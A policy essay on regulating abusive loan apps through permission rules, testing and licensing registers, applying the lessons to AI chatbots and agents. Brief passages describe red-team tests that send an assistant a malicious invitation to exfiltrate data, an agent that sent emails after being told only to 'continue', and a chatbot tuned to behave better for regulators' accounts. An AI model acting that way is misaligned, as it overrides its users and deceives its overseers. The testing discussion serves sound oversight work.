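A lender that can't read the contact list can read the call log instead. The log shows whom the borrower has phoned, how often and how recently, so it may be more useful to a debt collector than a contact list that includes people the borrower rarely calls. Akanji and colleagues found 31 approved apps that met Google's loan rules but broke a national rule. Of these, 25 requested access to the call log (23 in Nigeria and two in Kenya), and the other six requested the list of accounts on the phone.

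The researchers describe this as a loophole in Google's rules. The list of eight permissions does omit call logs, although Finextra's *Google bans personal loan apps from accessing user contacts* reported in 2023 that the ban included them. But Google had a separate rule for all apps. In October 2018, it announced that from the following January only a phone's main calling, texting or assistant app could read call logs or text messages (Rappler, 2018). Google allows exceptions, for example to verify an account by phone call, and a lender might have obtained one. The uses it refuses include "social graph and personality profiling", which is close to what a debt collector does with a call log.

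So either Google granted these lenders exceptions it should have refused, or it was not checking manifests against its own general rule. Adding call logs to the loan list, as the researchers recommend, would help mainly because a computer could then reject a loan app without anyone considering exceptions. Google is also narrowing contact access for apps in general. Its *Preview* (2026) of its permissions policy says that from 28 October 2026, apps built for Android 17 or later must use a tool that lets the user pick individual contacts, unless the developer can show that the app needs the whole list.

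### What the apps sent at launch

FlowDroid found a workable route from private data to the internet in 166 of the 317 apps, approved and delisted, that had broken rules on the combined list. Location was the most common data at risk, in 59 apps, followed by stored files, in 46. Only 14 apps had a route for contacts and 12 for text messages. Of the 166 apps, 148 ran on the test phone and 18 crashed, usually because they had detected the test device.

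Of the 37 apps that sent data at launch, 29 sent the phone's location, two sent the list of installed apps, and the other six took contacts, text messages, photo details and the list of installed apps. A reviewer who stopped at registration would therefore have caught six apps harvesting contacts, far fewer than the harassment would suggest. Many others would not continue past startup without sensitive permissions, and they may have collected contacts at a later stage that the tests never reached.

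Indonesia shows that a consent rule is hard to test. The researchers ran all 26 of its approved apps that had broken Google's rules, and none accessed contacts, call logs, messages or files at launch. Testers would have had to apply for a loan to see whether the apps asked for consent properly later on. A regulator could test more than a university can by giving its testers real identities and bank accounts set up for the purpose, and by defaulting on a few loans.

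### China's routine testing

China already tests apps routinely. ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chinese regulators named 82 apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat) for mishandling personal data. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state laboratory, ran the tests. An earlier round that year named 75, and the regulators removed 28 of them from Chinese app stores after they failed a second test. Public naming alone was therefore not enough to fix 37% of the apps.

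The industry ministry publishes its own lists. Its 61st, in December 2026, named 34 apps and software components, according to FintecDaily's *便荔卡包、桃多多、闪电贷借款等被工信部通报为违规APP* (2026). The ministry found eight of them on official websites rather than in a store, so its testing also covers sideloaded apps. The list cited a loan app from a small lender in Xi'an and two apps connected with buying on instalments, Bianli Kabao and Taoduoduo, for forced, frequent or excessive permission requests. Customers of the two instalment apps had already complained online about inflated prices, unclear fees and abusive debt collection. The test examined only data access, but it flagged two apps whose customers had reported harassment, which suggests that excessive permission requests are a useful warning sign.

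Most faults found in the tests are less serious than that. The most common in September was failing to disclose what data an app's embedded third-party code collected, which occurred in 49 of the 82 cases. This is easy to check and correct, but an app can fix its disclosure and keep collecting everything. The useful part of the Chinese method is its schedule, which includes a named laboratory, a published list, a second test, and removal of apps that fail the second test.

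### Limits on what an agent can reach

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to the permission ban is a limit on what an agent can access. The most powerful access on an Android phone comes from the accessibility service, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons for people who can't easily do so themselves. These abilities also suit an AI agent very well. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using the service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", except for tools made for disabled people. Other apps may still use it to follow a fixed script written by a person. Android now also has an optional Advanced Protection Mode that stops certain kinds of apps from using the service at all, according to Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026).

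The manifest shows whether an app uses the accessibility service, but not what decides which button to press next. A fixed script and a model on a remote server can send the phone the same taps. Google asks developers to explain their use of the service and submit a video of it, which resembles the self-declaration that let so many loan apps through. A better test would be to give the app an unfamiliar task and see whether it works out the steps.

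European regulators are meanwhile widening agents' access. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google objected, saying that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses the phone's safeguards and risks a security catastrophe. Google may require certification for five of the features, including the ability to operate other apps through simulated taps and typing. Bologa (2026) explains in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that the other six, including the microphone, the camera and the screen's contents, must be open to any app without certification, though user consent and privacy law still apply. Google has appealed.

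An agent without permission to read contacts could still collect names and messages from the screen whenever the user opens the address book or a chat, much as the predatory loan apps used the call log. A rule that required certification for tapping and typing but not for reading the screen would protect users better against unwanted actions than against covert copying of their data.

Bologa proposes tests that an independent certifier could run on an assistant whose job is to rearrange a meeting. The tester sends it a malicious invitation, tries to make it transfer data to an unapproved service, and withdraws its calendar permission to see whether it stops. Google's own assistant would face the same tests. These tests are good because it is clear when an assistant fails, and the result doesn't depend on whether the user clicked "allow". Bologa cites a researcher who told ChatGPT only to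 "continue" and found that it had sent emails from the researcher's account.

Platform owners have an interest in the result because they sell assistants too. In October 2026 Apple said it would tighten Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that gives an app access to nearly everything on the computer (Bloomberg, *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents*, 2026). Apple said that users would have to grant it through "very explicit user action". Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, expects Apple to exempt Siri, its own assistant, which would put competitors at a disadvantage, though he does not think Apple's motive is to protect Siri. He would rather have lawmakers write such rules. His concern is reasonable, and testing Siri alongside its rivals would partly address it. But a control in the operating system has an advantage over a store's rules, because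 it also applies to agents that users download from elsewhere, such as OpenClaw.

An agent could also have narrower access and still be useful. An assistant could draft messages to anyone but send them only to people the user had picked, just as the new Android tool limits contacts. That limit would have prevented Chris Boyd's assistant from spamming people he had not chosen. A tester can check it in a minute by telling the agent to send a message to a stranger.

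### What chatbot and image rules ask for

Laws on companion chatbots mix duties that are easy to test with others that are very hard to test. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

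A tester can check the notice by opening the chatbot and the reminder by timing it. The duties that matter more to a child in distress are less precise. SB 243 bars an operator from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. It also requires "reasonable measures" against producing sexual images for minors or urging them to engage in sexual conduct. The law requires the operator to publish the protocol on its website, so a regulator can read it there, but has to talk to the chatbot to find out whether it follows the protocol. The chatbot that misled Thongbue Wongbandue would have passed an inspection that looked only for a notice on the opening screen.

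The EU's ban on nudification is closer to a testable rule. *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) reports that the ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's wording, which covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

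The ban that lawmakers agreed in May covers three kinds of conduct, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026): selling a system made for nudification, selling one without reasonable safety measures against it, and using a system to make such images. An app that advertises undressing is easy to judge, but judging a general image tool depends on what counts as reasonable. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards that providers need. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

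If a regulator tests an app with a photo of a consenting volunteer, the resulting image seems to be lawful under the wording Jarovsky quotes. If it uses a picture of a woman who does not exist, as the Tech Transparency Project did, the image shows no identifiable person. Neither test shows the app doing something forbidden, but both provide evidence about its safeguards, because a tool that undresses the volunteer without checking for consent would do the same to anybody. The guidelines could state that this kind of result is enough to show that an app lacks reasonable safety measures.

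Custom GPTs need a similar procedure. These are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can share, and OpenAI's usage policies apply to them. A tester can write prompts that invite each forbidden kind of answer, send them to every custom GPT in a category, have another model grade the replies, and check a sample of the grades by hand. Sending the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT helps locate the fault. If both give the forbidden answer, the fault lies in the underlying model, and removing one custom GPT would achieve little.

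### How many conversations a test needs

A tester can check whether an app declares a permission by reading its manifest once. Chatbots generate their replies partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. One conversation therefore shows almost nothing about a chatbot that usually behaves well, and a tester has to hold many and count the failures.

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations of a certain kind, for example by missing a clear sign that a child is suicidal. If each conversation is independent of the others, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs that number to fall to 5% or less:

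(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With a failure rate of 1%, the answer is 299 conversations. At 0.1% it is 2,995.

| Failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Failures in a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

For small rates, three divided by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. The nudification researchers needed little effort because, as in the first row, an app that undresses women on request will usually do it within a few tries. The later rows apply to a large, careful company whose chatbot rarely fails but has so many users that the failures still harm a lot of people.

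A run of 299 test conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time in that kind of conversation, but not that it is safe. A law that required such a run would also fail many fairly good products, since a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of failing at least once. A fairer rule would use a larger sample and state how many failures it allows. Lawmakers may dislike writing down an acceptable number of missed suicidal children, but a law that only requires "reasonable measures" leaves a court to decide that number.

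The calculation also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. A rate measured on adults asking for recipes doesn't apply to 13-year-olds at two in the morning, so the tester needs a separate sample for each situation that matters. Five situations at the 1% level take 1,495 conversations. If each runs to 40 messages, because the danger builds up slowly, the test needs nearly 60,000 messages. Using a second model to play the user and a third to mark the replies makes a test of this size practical, but people then have to check that the simulated child behaves like a real one and that the marking is right.

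### Why one test expires

A regulator who has tested a loan app can record its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the app's file that changes if anything in the file changes. Akanji and colleagues want regulators to publish these fingerprints so that anyone can check whether the app in the store is the one the regulator approved. An operator can still release a new version, but anyone who checks the fingerprint can detect the change.

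Outsiders cannot fingerprint a chatbot that runs on a company's servers. The company can replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or loosen a filter overnight without changing the app on the phone. If a separate provider updates the model, even the app's operator may not know. The 299 conversations are then a record of a product that no longer exists, and nobody outside the company can tell when it changed.

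To reduce this problem, the law can require the company to give each combination of model, instructions and filters a version number, report changes to the regulator before they reach users, and keep old versions available for testing after an accident. The regulator can repeat a smaller test every month and a full one after each major change, much as the Chinese laboratory returns to apps that have already failed once. Tests have to run from ordinary accounts on ordinary phones. Since 18 loan apps could detect and reject a researcher's device, a company could also learn to recognise a regulator's account and make its chatbot respond to it more carefully than usual.

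Open-weight models are easier in this one respect because each model is a file with a fingerprint, and a test result stays valid for that exact file for as long as anyone uses it. But anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the tester's report would not cover the altered copy.

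## Licensing operators and publishing a register

Testing apps takes time, and the next update may make the results out of date. Most of the countries that fought abusive loan apps therefore also required lenders to get a licence or an approval, published a register of those that had one, and told all others to stop operating. An enforcer can then act against an unlisted app without proving that it harmed anybody.

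Licensing operators and publishing a register saves regulators a great deal of work. The Philippine privacy regulator needed hundreds of complaints, a task force and a technical report to act against three lenders. The country's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which licenses lending companies, says only the platforms listed on its website may operate legally, according to The Voice Newsweekly. On 15 August 2025 it ordered seven lending apps to stop operating because they had not registered, according to Manila Bulletin's *SEC stops operations of 7 unregistered online lending platforms* (2025).

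A register also works better against clones than a list of banned apps. An operator can escape a blocklist by renaming the app, but the renamed app won't be on the register. However, honest new operators have to wait for approval. Registration may also reassure people more than it should, since about half of the approved apps that Akanji and colleagues tested broke a rule that applied to them.

Five countries have built their registers quite differently.

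| Country | What the regulator lists | How an entry gets there | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Apps, each tied to a bank or finance company | The lender enters it, and the central bank does not check it | Google has required a listing since January 2026 |
| Nigeria | Approved digital lenders | The consumer protection agency approves an application | A court suspended the 2025 regulations in April 2026 |
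| Philippines | Companies and the platforms they have disclosed | The company discloses the platform to the SEC | The SEC stopped taking new entries in October 2026 |
| Kenya | Companies, some with a brand name | The central bank reviews the company | The list is still growing slowly |
| Indonesia | Platforms, with the company behind each | The financial regulator licenses the company | The regulator stopped accepting newcomers in 2020 |

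### Who vouches for the app

The Reserve Bank of India's directions of 8 May 2025 gave banks and finance companies until 15 June to enter their apps in its reporting system. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) said its public list of these apps was for the "limited purpose" of helping customers check whether an app was really connected with the lender it named. It publishes the lenders' data "without any further validation check", and the list updates automatically whenever a lender adds or deletes an app.

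Google's *Personal Loans in India* now requires every personal loan app in its Indian store to have both a licence from the central bank and a place on this list. The rule applied to new apps from 30 October 2025, and apps already in the store had until 28 January 2026. Apps that only find customers for other lenders are also covered, and they must name all of those lenders in their store descriptions. Since nearly all Indian smartphones run Android, an unlisted lender has lost its easiest way to reach borrowers.

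Google relies on a list that the central bank does not check, and the bank designed the list for a narrower purpose. Google's help page describes it as a list of "all digital lending apps" that provide personal loans in India, but it contains only the apps that lenders chose to report. This leaves a gap, because each institution could easily assume that the other had checked an app.

The list is still useful because a gang with no lender behind it has to persuade a company with a licence and an address to vouch for its app. If the app then harasses people, the central bank knows whose licence to threaten. The main weakness is that a lender could vouch for anyone who pays, as might the dormant lenders that worried the central bank's working group. Because the list updates automatically, such a lender could add a clone soon after Google removed the original app. A waiting period of a week or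 two for new entries, with a check of the app's manifest, would be a small burden on honest lenders.

Kenya and Indonesia check the company before listing it, which is slower. The Central Bank of Kenya began licensing digital lenders in 2022 and had licensed 126 of more than 700 applicants by June 2025. When the application period closed in September 2022, it ordered only non-applicants to stop lending. Hundreds of lenders could therefore keep operating while they waited, which made the list much less useful because an app missing from it was not necessarily illegal.

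The Kenyan directory is also mainly a list of companies, and only some entries include a brand that borrowers would recognise. Akanji and colleagues collected only about a quarter as many approved Kenyan apps as there were licensed companies, probably in part because some licensed lenders have no app. But to check whether an app is legal, a borrower has to work out which company runs it, and abusive operators have an incentive to hide that.

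Indonesia's Financial Services Authority publishes a register of platforms with their company names and web addresses, so a borrower can look up the name shown on the screen. It stopped accepting new online lenders in February 2020, when about 160 were listed, and by 2025 fewer than 100 remained. A shorter register is easier to supervise, but it did not end illegal lending, and over the same years an Indonesian task force blocked thousands of unlisted lenders.

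None of these lists includes the file fingerprints that Akanji and colleagues recommend, so users cannot tell from an entry whether an app has changed since it was listed.

### When a register stops changing

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission began registering digital lenders under interim rules in 2022. It replaced these on 21 July 2025 with full regulations, which the law firm Templars described in a client alert, *The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission Sets Deadline for Registration* (2025). All lenders, including those registered under the old rules, had until 5 January 2026 to comply. After that date, the commission could tell app stores to remove unregistered lenders and payment companies to stop serving them. In India, by contrast, Google enforces the central bank's list through its own store policy.

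Besides loan apps, the Nigerian regulations covered "buy now, pay later" services, loan comparison websites, and airtime lending, in which customers get phone credit in advance and pay for it later. Fabunmi (2026) reports in *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria's licensed loan App list* that the Federal High Court in Lagos suspended the regulations on 15 April 2026 in a lawsuit by the Wireless Application Service Providers Association of Nigeria, a telecoms trade group. Airtime lending seems the most likely reason for a telecoms association to sue. If so, the commission's decision to regulate airtime lending led to the suspension of the rules on loan sharks as well.

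The suspension left people unsure who had approval. On 27 June the Nigerian newspaper P.M. News reported that the commission had approved 48 more loan apps, bringing the total to 505. The next day the paper reported that the commission denied this, saying it was obeying the court and had approved nobody under the suspended regulations. Earlier that month the commission had also denied approving nine companies to lend airtime.

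In November 2021 the Philippine SEC stopped accepting new online lending platforms, and the freeze lasted almost five years. New apps kept appearing, although in theory the freeze made enforcement easy because any app launched after it began was illegal. In January 2026 the SEC warned the public about 22 illegal lending apps, besides the seven it had ordered to stop in August 2025, according to Fintech News Philippines. The freeze also protected companies that already had platforms from new competition, whether or not they treated borrowers well.

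The SEC announced the end of the freeze on 7 July 2026. *SEC reopens online lending registrations* (2026) quotes its wish to "promote responsible innovation" and "stimulate economic activity". A draft circular in March would have had the SEC classify each platform before launch, but a revised draft in June instead required companies to disclose each platform's brand, app, website and domains to a central registry, according to SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan's *SEC revises recent draft circular on online lending platforms*. Disclosure is quicker, but it gives the SEC less chance to spot a bad platform before people borrow from it.

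The final rules, which took effect on 1 August, limit each company to five platforms. According to *Online lenders face tougher SEC rules as registration freeze nears end* (Romero, 2026), the SEC said the limit was meant to keep supervision effective and the risk to consumers manageable. A lending company must have 10 million pesos in paid-up capital for its first platform and another 10 million for each additional one. A financing company, which operates under a separate law, needs twice as much. A single certificate covers all of a company's platforms, so the company can lose its whole business because of abuse on one of them.

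Three months later the SEC closed the register again, accepting no new platforms from 29 October, according to *突发！菲律宾暂停受理在线借贷平台OLP登记* (2026) in FintecDaily, a Chinese trade publication whose readers include companies that lend in the Philippines. Applications already in the system would go ahead. FintecDaily guesses that the rush of applications since August strained the SEC's capacity to review them. An industry source told the publication that the trade in bought and rented licences would now pick up.

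This second freeze barred newcomers and also stopped companies from updating the details of platforms they had already disclosed, such as the logo or web address. A company that changes its web address therefore cannot report the change, and borrowers cannot tell the real new address from a fake one. The July rules gave existing companies 180 days, until late January 2027, to reduce their platforms to the number their capital supports, but the channel for reporting changes closed about halfway through that period. Unless the SEC reopens the channel or extends the period, some companies may be unable to meet the deadline.

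### Apps hidden behind a real licence

Delisha Lending Investor and Trading Corp. had a Philippine lending licence and ran four apps that it never disclosed: Peso Cow, Peso Cow - Mabilis Pera Loan, Bingo Peso and Kapit Cash. It kept them running throughout the freeze. On 15 June 2026 the SEC revoked its licence and fined seven officers and directors 50,000 pesos each (Romero, 2026, *Delisha Lending shut down by SEC*). In its order, the SEC called the violations "substantial, systemic, and deliberate".

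One of the four apps, Peso Cow - Mabilis Pera Loan, was among seven that the SEC had ordered to stop in August 2025, when it treated the app as an unregistered platform. The SEC penalised the licensed company behind the app ten months later. It could tell from the register that the app was illegal, but not who was running it, and an operator who stays unknown can release another app.

The SEC could have caught Delisha more easily by checking its filings, since the company had failed to file required reports and pay its annual fees from 2014 to 2025. A computer could have flagged the missing reports and suspended the licence after a year or two, without anybody looking at an app. A licence that stays valid through twelve years of missed filings is also attractive to rent.

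Other licensed lenders did much the same:

- Microdot was a registered lending company when the SEC ordered it to stop in October 2025. The order named nine platforms, and Microdot had failed to disclose some of those it ran, according to Manila Bulletin's *SEC orders Microdot to stop lending operations for violation of rules* (2025).
- Umeta ran four unrecorded platforms and collected debts unfairly, according to Manila Bulletin's *SEC orders Umeta to stop unauthorized online lending platforms* (2026).
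- Hupan did business as Cashme, Sukiloan, Pesopoly and LoanTayo, and also ran an unregistered app called Magic Peso. The SEC investigated after customers complained, according to Fintech News Philippines' *SEC sanctions Hupan, Hi-Fin lending firms for breaches*.

These cases come from the SEC's own announcements, so they include only the evasions it caught. Hupan's case shows that a register doesn't replace complaints, because somebody still has to notice the unlisted app and report it.

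The July rules try to address hidden apps by defining what counts as one platform. The SEC identifies a platform by the name, brand or app that the borrower sees, as the law firm ACCRALAW explains in *A Controlled Reopening of the Online Lending Industry*. Two apps with different names can count as two platforms even if they share software, servers and staff. Companies may not rebrand, outsource or split up a business to get round the limits, and the SEC can examine a platform's ownership, contracts and technology to decide which company is responsible.

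This is a good definition because an operator can't avoid it by rearranging its computers. But the capital rule gives companies a new reason to hide apps. A lending company with four disclosed platforms now needs 40 million pesos in capital, while Delisha's officers paid 350,000 pesos in fines for four undisclosed ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company keeps its capital and Delisha also lost its licence, but a company that expects to survive only a year or two may not care much about the licence.

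### Borrowed names

Other operators used the name of a licensed company without being on the register. On 30 October 2026 the SEC ordered the platform Peso Flow to close its website, apps and social media accounts. Peso Flow had no authority to lend and was using the corporate identity of a registered financing company, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SEC orders shutdown of online lending platform over unauthorized operations* (2026). Days later, Newsbytes.PH's *SEC flags Facebook accounts impersonating online lender Tekwang* (2026) reported another order, against accounts offering loans under the name of Tekwang Lending. In June the SEC had warned about websites, apps and social media accounts that misused the names of several real lenders, including the well-known Tala, according to The Manila Times' *Regulator warns vs fake online lending platforms* (2026).

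Careful borrowers are especially vulnerable to this trick. A borrower sees a company name in the app, looks it up on the regulator's website, finds a genuine licence and borrows. The check fails because she looked up the company instead of looking up the app to see which company had claimed it. India's list makes the second check possible, since only the lender can add an app. If somebody used an Indian lender's name without its knowledge, the app would be missing from that lender's entries.

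The check would be stronger if the register included technical details that identify each app. Every app in Google's store has a unique package name, and developers sign their apps with a private key that an impostor doesn't have. If the register listed the package name and the public certificate that matches the key, Google could compare them automatically and the store could link to the official entry, so borrowers would not have to look anything up. This would not help with a fake Facebook page that sends people to a chat, so Facebook would have to run its own check on anyone who advertises loans.

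Taking a company off the register doesn't necessarily end its business. The SEC revoked Digido Finance's registration and licence in 2025, but the company kept lending. In February 2026 the SEC ordered it to stop permanently and fined it 600,000 pesos, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SEC orders Digido to halt operations, fines firm ₱600,000* (2026). A register works only if the businesses that operators depend on check it before accepting a company and keep checking it afterward.

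### China's register of AI services

China already has a public register for AI. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

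A company that offers its own model goes through the full filing, while a company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can go through a lighter registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing and 105 apps or features had registered locally. The regulator publishes the names of the services and companies and requires each app to show users the name and filing number of the model it runs on.

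For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The stated pass mark is useful because it makes clear how many failures the regulator will tolerate, but it is low for the most serious dangers of a companion chatbot. A service could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass, and the questions are single prompts rather than weeks of conversation.

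The standard's list of 31 kinds of risk also reflects the government's priorities. It starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines state power, and then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A filing number is therefore better evidence to a parent that the company has satisfied the censors than that its chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager.

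App stores do much of the enforcement. China's 2023 rules on deep synthesis, its term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, require stores to verify an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Around the start of August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed dozens of ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such apps needed a Chinese permit. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and to check how the apps label it.

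China's arrangement is closer to India's than it may look. In both countries, app stores refuse apps that are missing from an official list, and each app is backed by a model provider in China or a lender in India. However, the Chinese regulator inspects services before listing them, and it can block foreign websites that have not filed. Democracies could copy the filing numbers and store checks without the blocking or political tests, but they would have to accept that some unlisted services stay reachable on the web.

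### The dispute over licensing AI

Americans argued about licences for AI most intensely in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, replied that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. They argued that too many people would be able to train capable models and that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies.

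That argument was mostly about powerful models. The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale made a case that fits applications better. They proposed treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer shows that it meets standards such as safety, accuracy and fairness. Their reasoning, which also underlies a loan register, is that the company knows far more about its product than the regulator or the people it might injure, so the company should have to produce the evidence.

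The record on lending supports arguments both for and against licensing. Registers let the Philippine SEC act against seven apps in a day and gave Google a simple test for Indian lenders. But a freeze kept newcomers out of the Philippine market for nearly five years, and hundreds of Kenyan lenders were left waiting for approval. Established companies can afford capital requirements and lawyers, and may welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't meet. Critics raised this concern as soon as Altman made his licensing proposal, and the Philippine freeze suggests it was reasonable.

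Licensing chatbots raises a free-speech objection that licensing lenders does not, because a chatbot's output is much closer to speech than a loan is. American courts are very suspicious of any law that requires permission to publish. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case declined, at that stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but other judges may disagree. China's standard shows that licensing can become a way to control a chatbot's politics.

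A register that only requires disclosure would avoid much of this difficulty. The company would have to identify itself, describe its product and report on its safety tests, but the regulator could not refuse an entry because it disliked what the chatbot said. It could remove a company for lying or ignoring an order. The Philippine SEC chose a similar approach in June 2026. Under both, a bad product can reach the public before anyone has looked at it. That risk seems acceptable for lawful products whose harms are in dispute.

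### What to list when one developer has hundreds of chatbots

A lender with nine apps was a large operation by Philippine standards. A chatbot developer can exceed that in an afternoon, because a new chatbot may need only a name, a picture and a few paragraphs of instructions. OpenAI said in January 2024 that people had created more than 3 million custom GPTs. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person, and most of the list would be out of date before the review ended.

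So each entry in the register has to cover something larger than a single chatbot. If the Philippine SEC applied its definition of a lending platform to chatbots, Character.AI would be one entry, because users know it by that name and use it through one app. The thousands of characters inside it would be content that the company is responsible for, much as a lender is responsible for its collection agents. A developer that released 200 companion apps under 200 names would need 200 entries, and the register would show that one company was behind them all.

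A limit of five apps would not transfer as well to AI. A lender has little honest reason to offer the same loan under nine names, but a developer may have good reasons to make a language tutor, a museum guide and a chatbot that answers tax questions. A regulator could limit only companion apps, or charge a fee per app that rises with the number a developer registers. It could also set no limit, but treat many near-identical apps as a warning sign and test the developers who release the most of them first.

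China's two tracks let the regulator assess a model once, even when hundreds of apps run on it, and ask each app's operator for a short entry that refers to the model. If the model turns out to be dangerous, officials can find every app built on it in the register. But an app's own instructions can make a good model behave badly, for example by telling a chatbot to insist that it is human or to discourage users from leaving. The short entry should therefore cover these instructions too, and tests should run on the finished app.

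A useful entry would contain a small number of facts that somebody can check:

- the legal name of the company, and a person in the country who can receive an order
- every app, website and account through which people reach the service, with package names and signing keys
- the model provider and the current version of the model, instructions and filters
- the minimum age, and how the company checks it
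- the date and result of the last safety test

Most of these facts go out of date, so the entry should lapse unless the company confirms it every few months. It should also lapse when the company changes owners. These rules would make an AI licence much harder to rent or sell than a Philippine lending licence, and would have removed Delisha's from the register about a decade earlier.

### Where a register fits

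Companion chatbots suit a register best. They are lawful, they trade under brand names they want people to remember, and the larger ones depend on app stores and subscription payments. App stores and payment companies could check an official list, as Google does in India. Listing should start with companion services that allow minors or have many users, because a hobbyist with 40 users would face the same paperwork as a large company despite posing much less risk. A parent could look up who runs an app and when it was last tested. Each entry should state plainly that listing does not mean the app is safe, as India's central bank did when it published its list.

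A register would be pointless for nudification apps because there is no lawful version to approve. Where the law bans them, a store only needs to establish what the app does. Regulators might still list general image tools with the safeguards their makers claim to have, so that testers can check those claims. For nudification apps, a shared list of banned names, developer accounts and signing keys would be more useful to stores and payment companies than a register, even though operators will keep renaming their products.

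A register would work better for some AI agents than for others. A company that sells an agent can apply for a listing, and a phone's operating system could check the register before letting the agent read the screen or press buttons. The European Commission has already allowed Google to require certification for some of that access. But anyone can copy and change the agent OpenClaw, so thousands of people may each be running a slightly different version, and no company could keep its entry accurate. For such agents, limits built into the phone or computer matter more than a register.

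## Making the supplier behind the app answerable

Many operators of abusive loan apps in India had no licence to lend. Instead, they paid a licensed finance company a commission to lend in its name. The finance company had a known address and could lose its licence, so the central bank held it responsible for what the operator did. Model providers, the companies whose AI models many applications run on, are in a similar position, though they have less control over those applications.

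### How operators rented a licence

The Hindu's *ED attaches ₹86.65 crore in micro-loans fraud case* gives an account of the arrangement from the Enforcement Directorate, the Indian agency that investigates money laundering. Chinese-funded technology companies wanted to lend on a large scale but were unlikely to get a licence. They signed agreements with "defunct" finance companies, supplied the money and set the interest and fees. On paper, the finance company had hired the technology company to find customers. The agency put the proceeds at more than Rs 9.4 billion.

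In 2021, the central bank's working group had described a version of this that it called "rent-an-NBFC", after the Indian term for a finance company that is not a bank (non-banking financial company). The operator guaranteed the finance company against the first part of any losses. Suppose a finance company recorded Rs 100 million of loans as its own, and the operator promised to cover the first Rs 30 million of losses. If borrowers failed to repay Rs 20 million, the operator would pay all of it and the finance company would lose nothing. The finance company would therefore have little reason to care who was borrowing or how the operator collected. The operator was the real lender, but it did not have to hold the capital that the central bank requires of lenders.

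Finance companies were cheap to set up and lightly supervised. Saha reported in *Enforcement Directorate wants RBI to block NBFCs on a Chinese string* that a licence required only Rs 20 million of the company's own funds. The Enforcement Directorate had listed 40 finance companies as fronts and asked the central bank to cancel their licences. The working group noted that some licensed companies didn't even have a website. A rented licence also helped apps meet Google's rules. According to DT Next's *Google Play purges over 2K predatory personal loan apps in India*, the 2022 rules for Google's Indian store accepted an unlicensed app if the developer declared that it only served a registered lender.

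Some of the finance companies probably knew what they were selling. In March 2023 the Enforcement Directorate (2023) accused three of them, X10, Track Fin-ed and Jamnadas Morarjee, of knowingly lending their names to Chinese-controlled companies for commission. A special court in Bengaluru agreed to hear the case, but that is not a finding of guilt.

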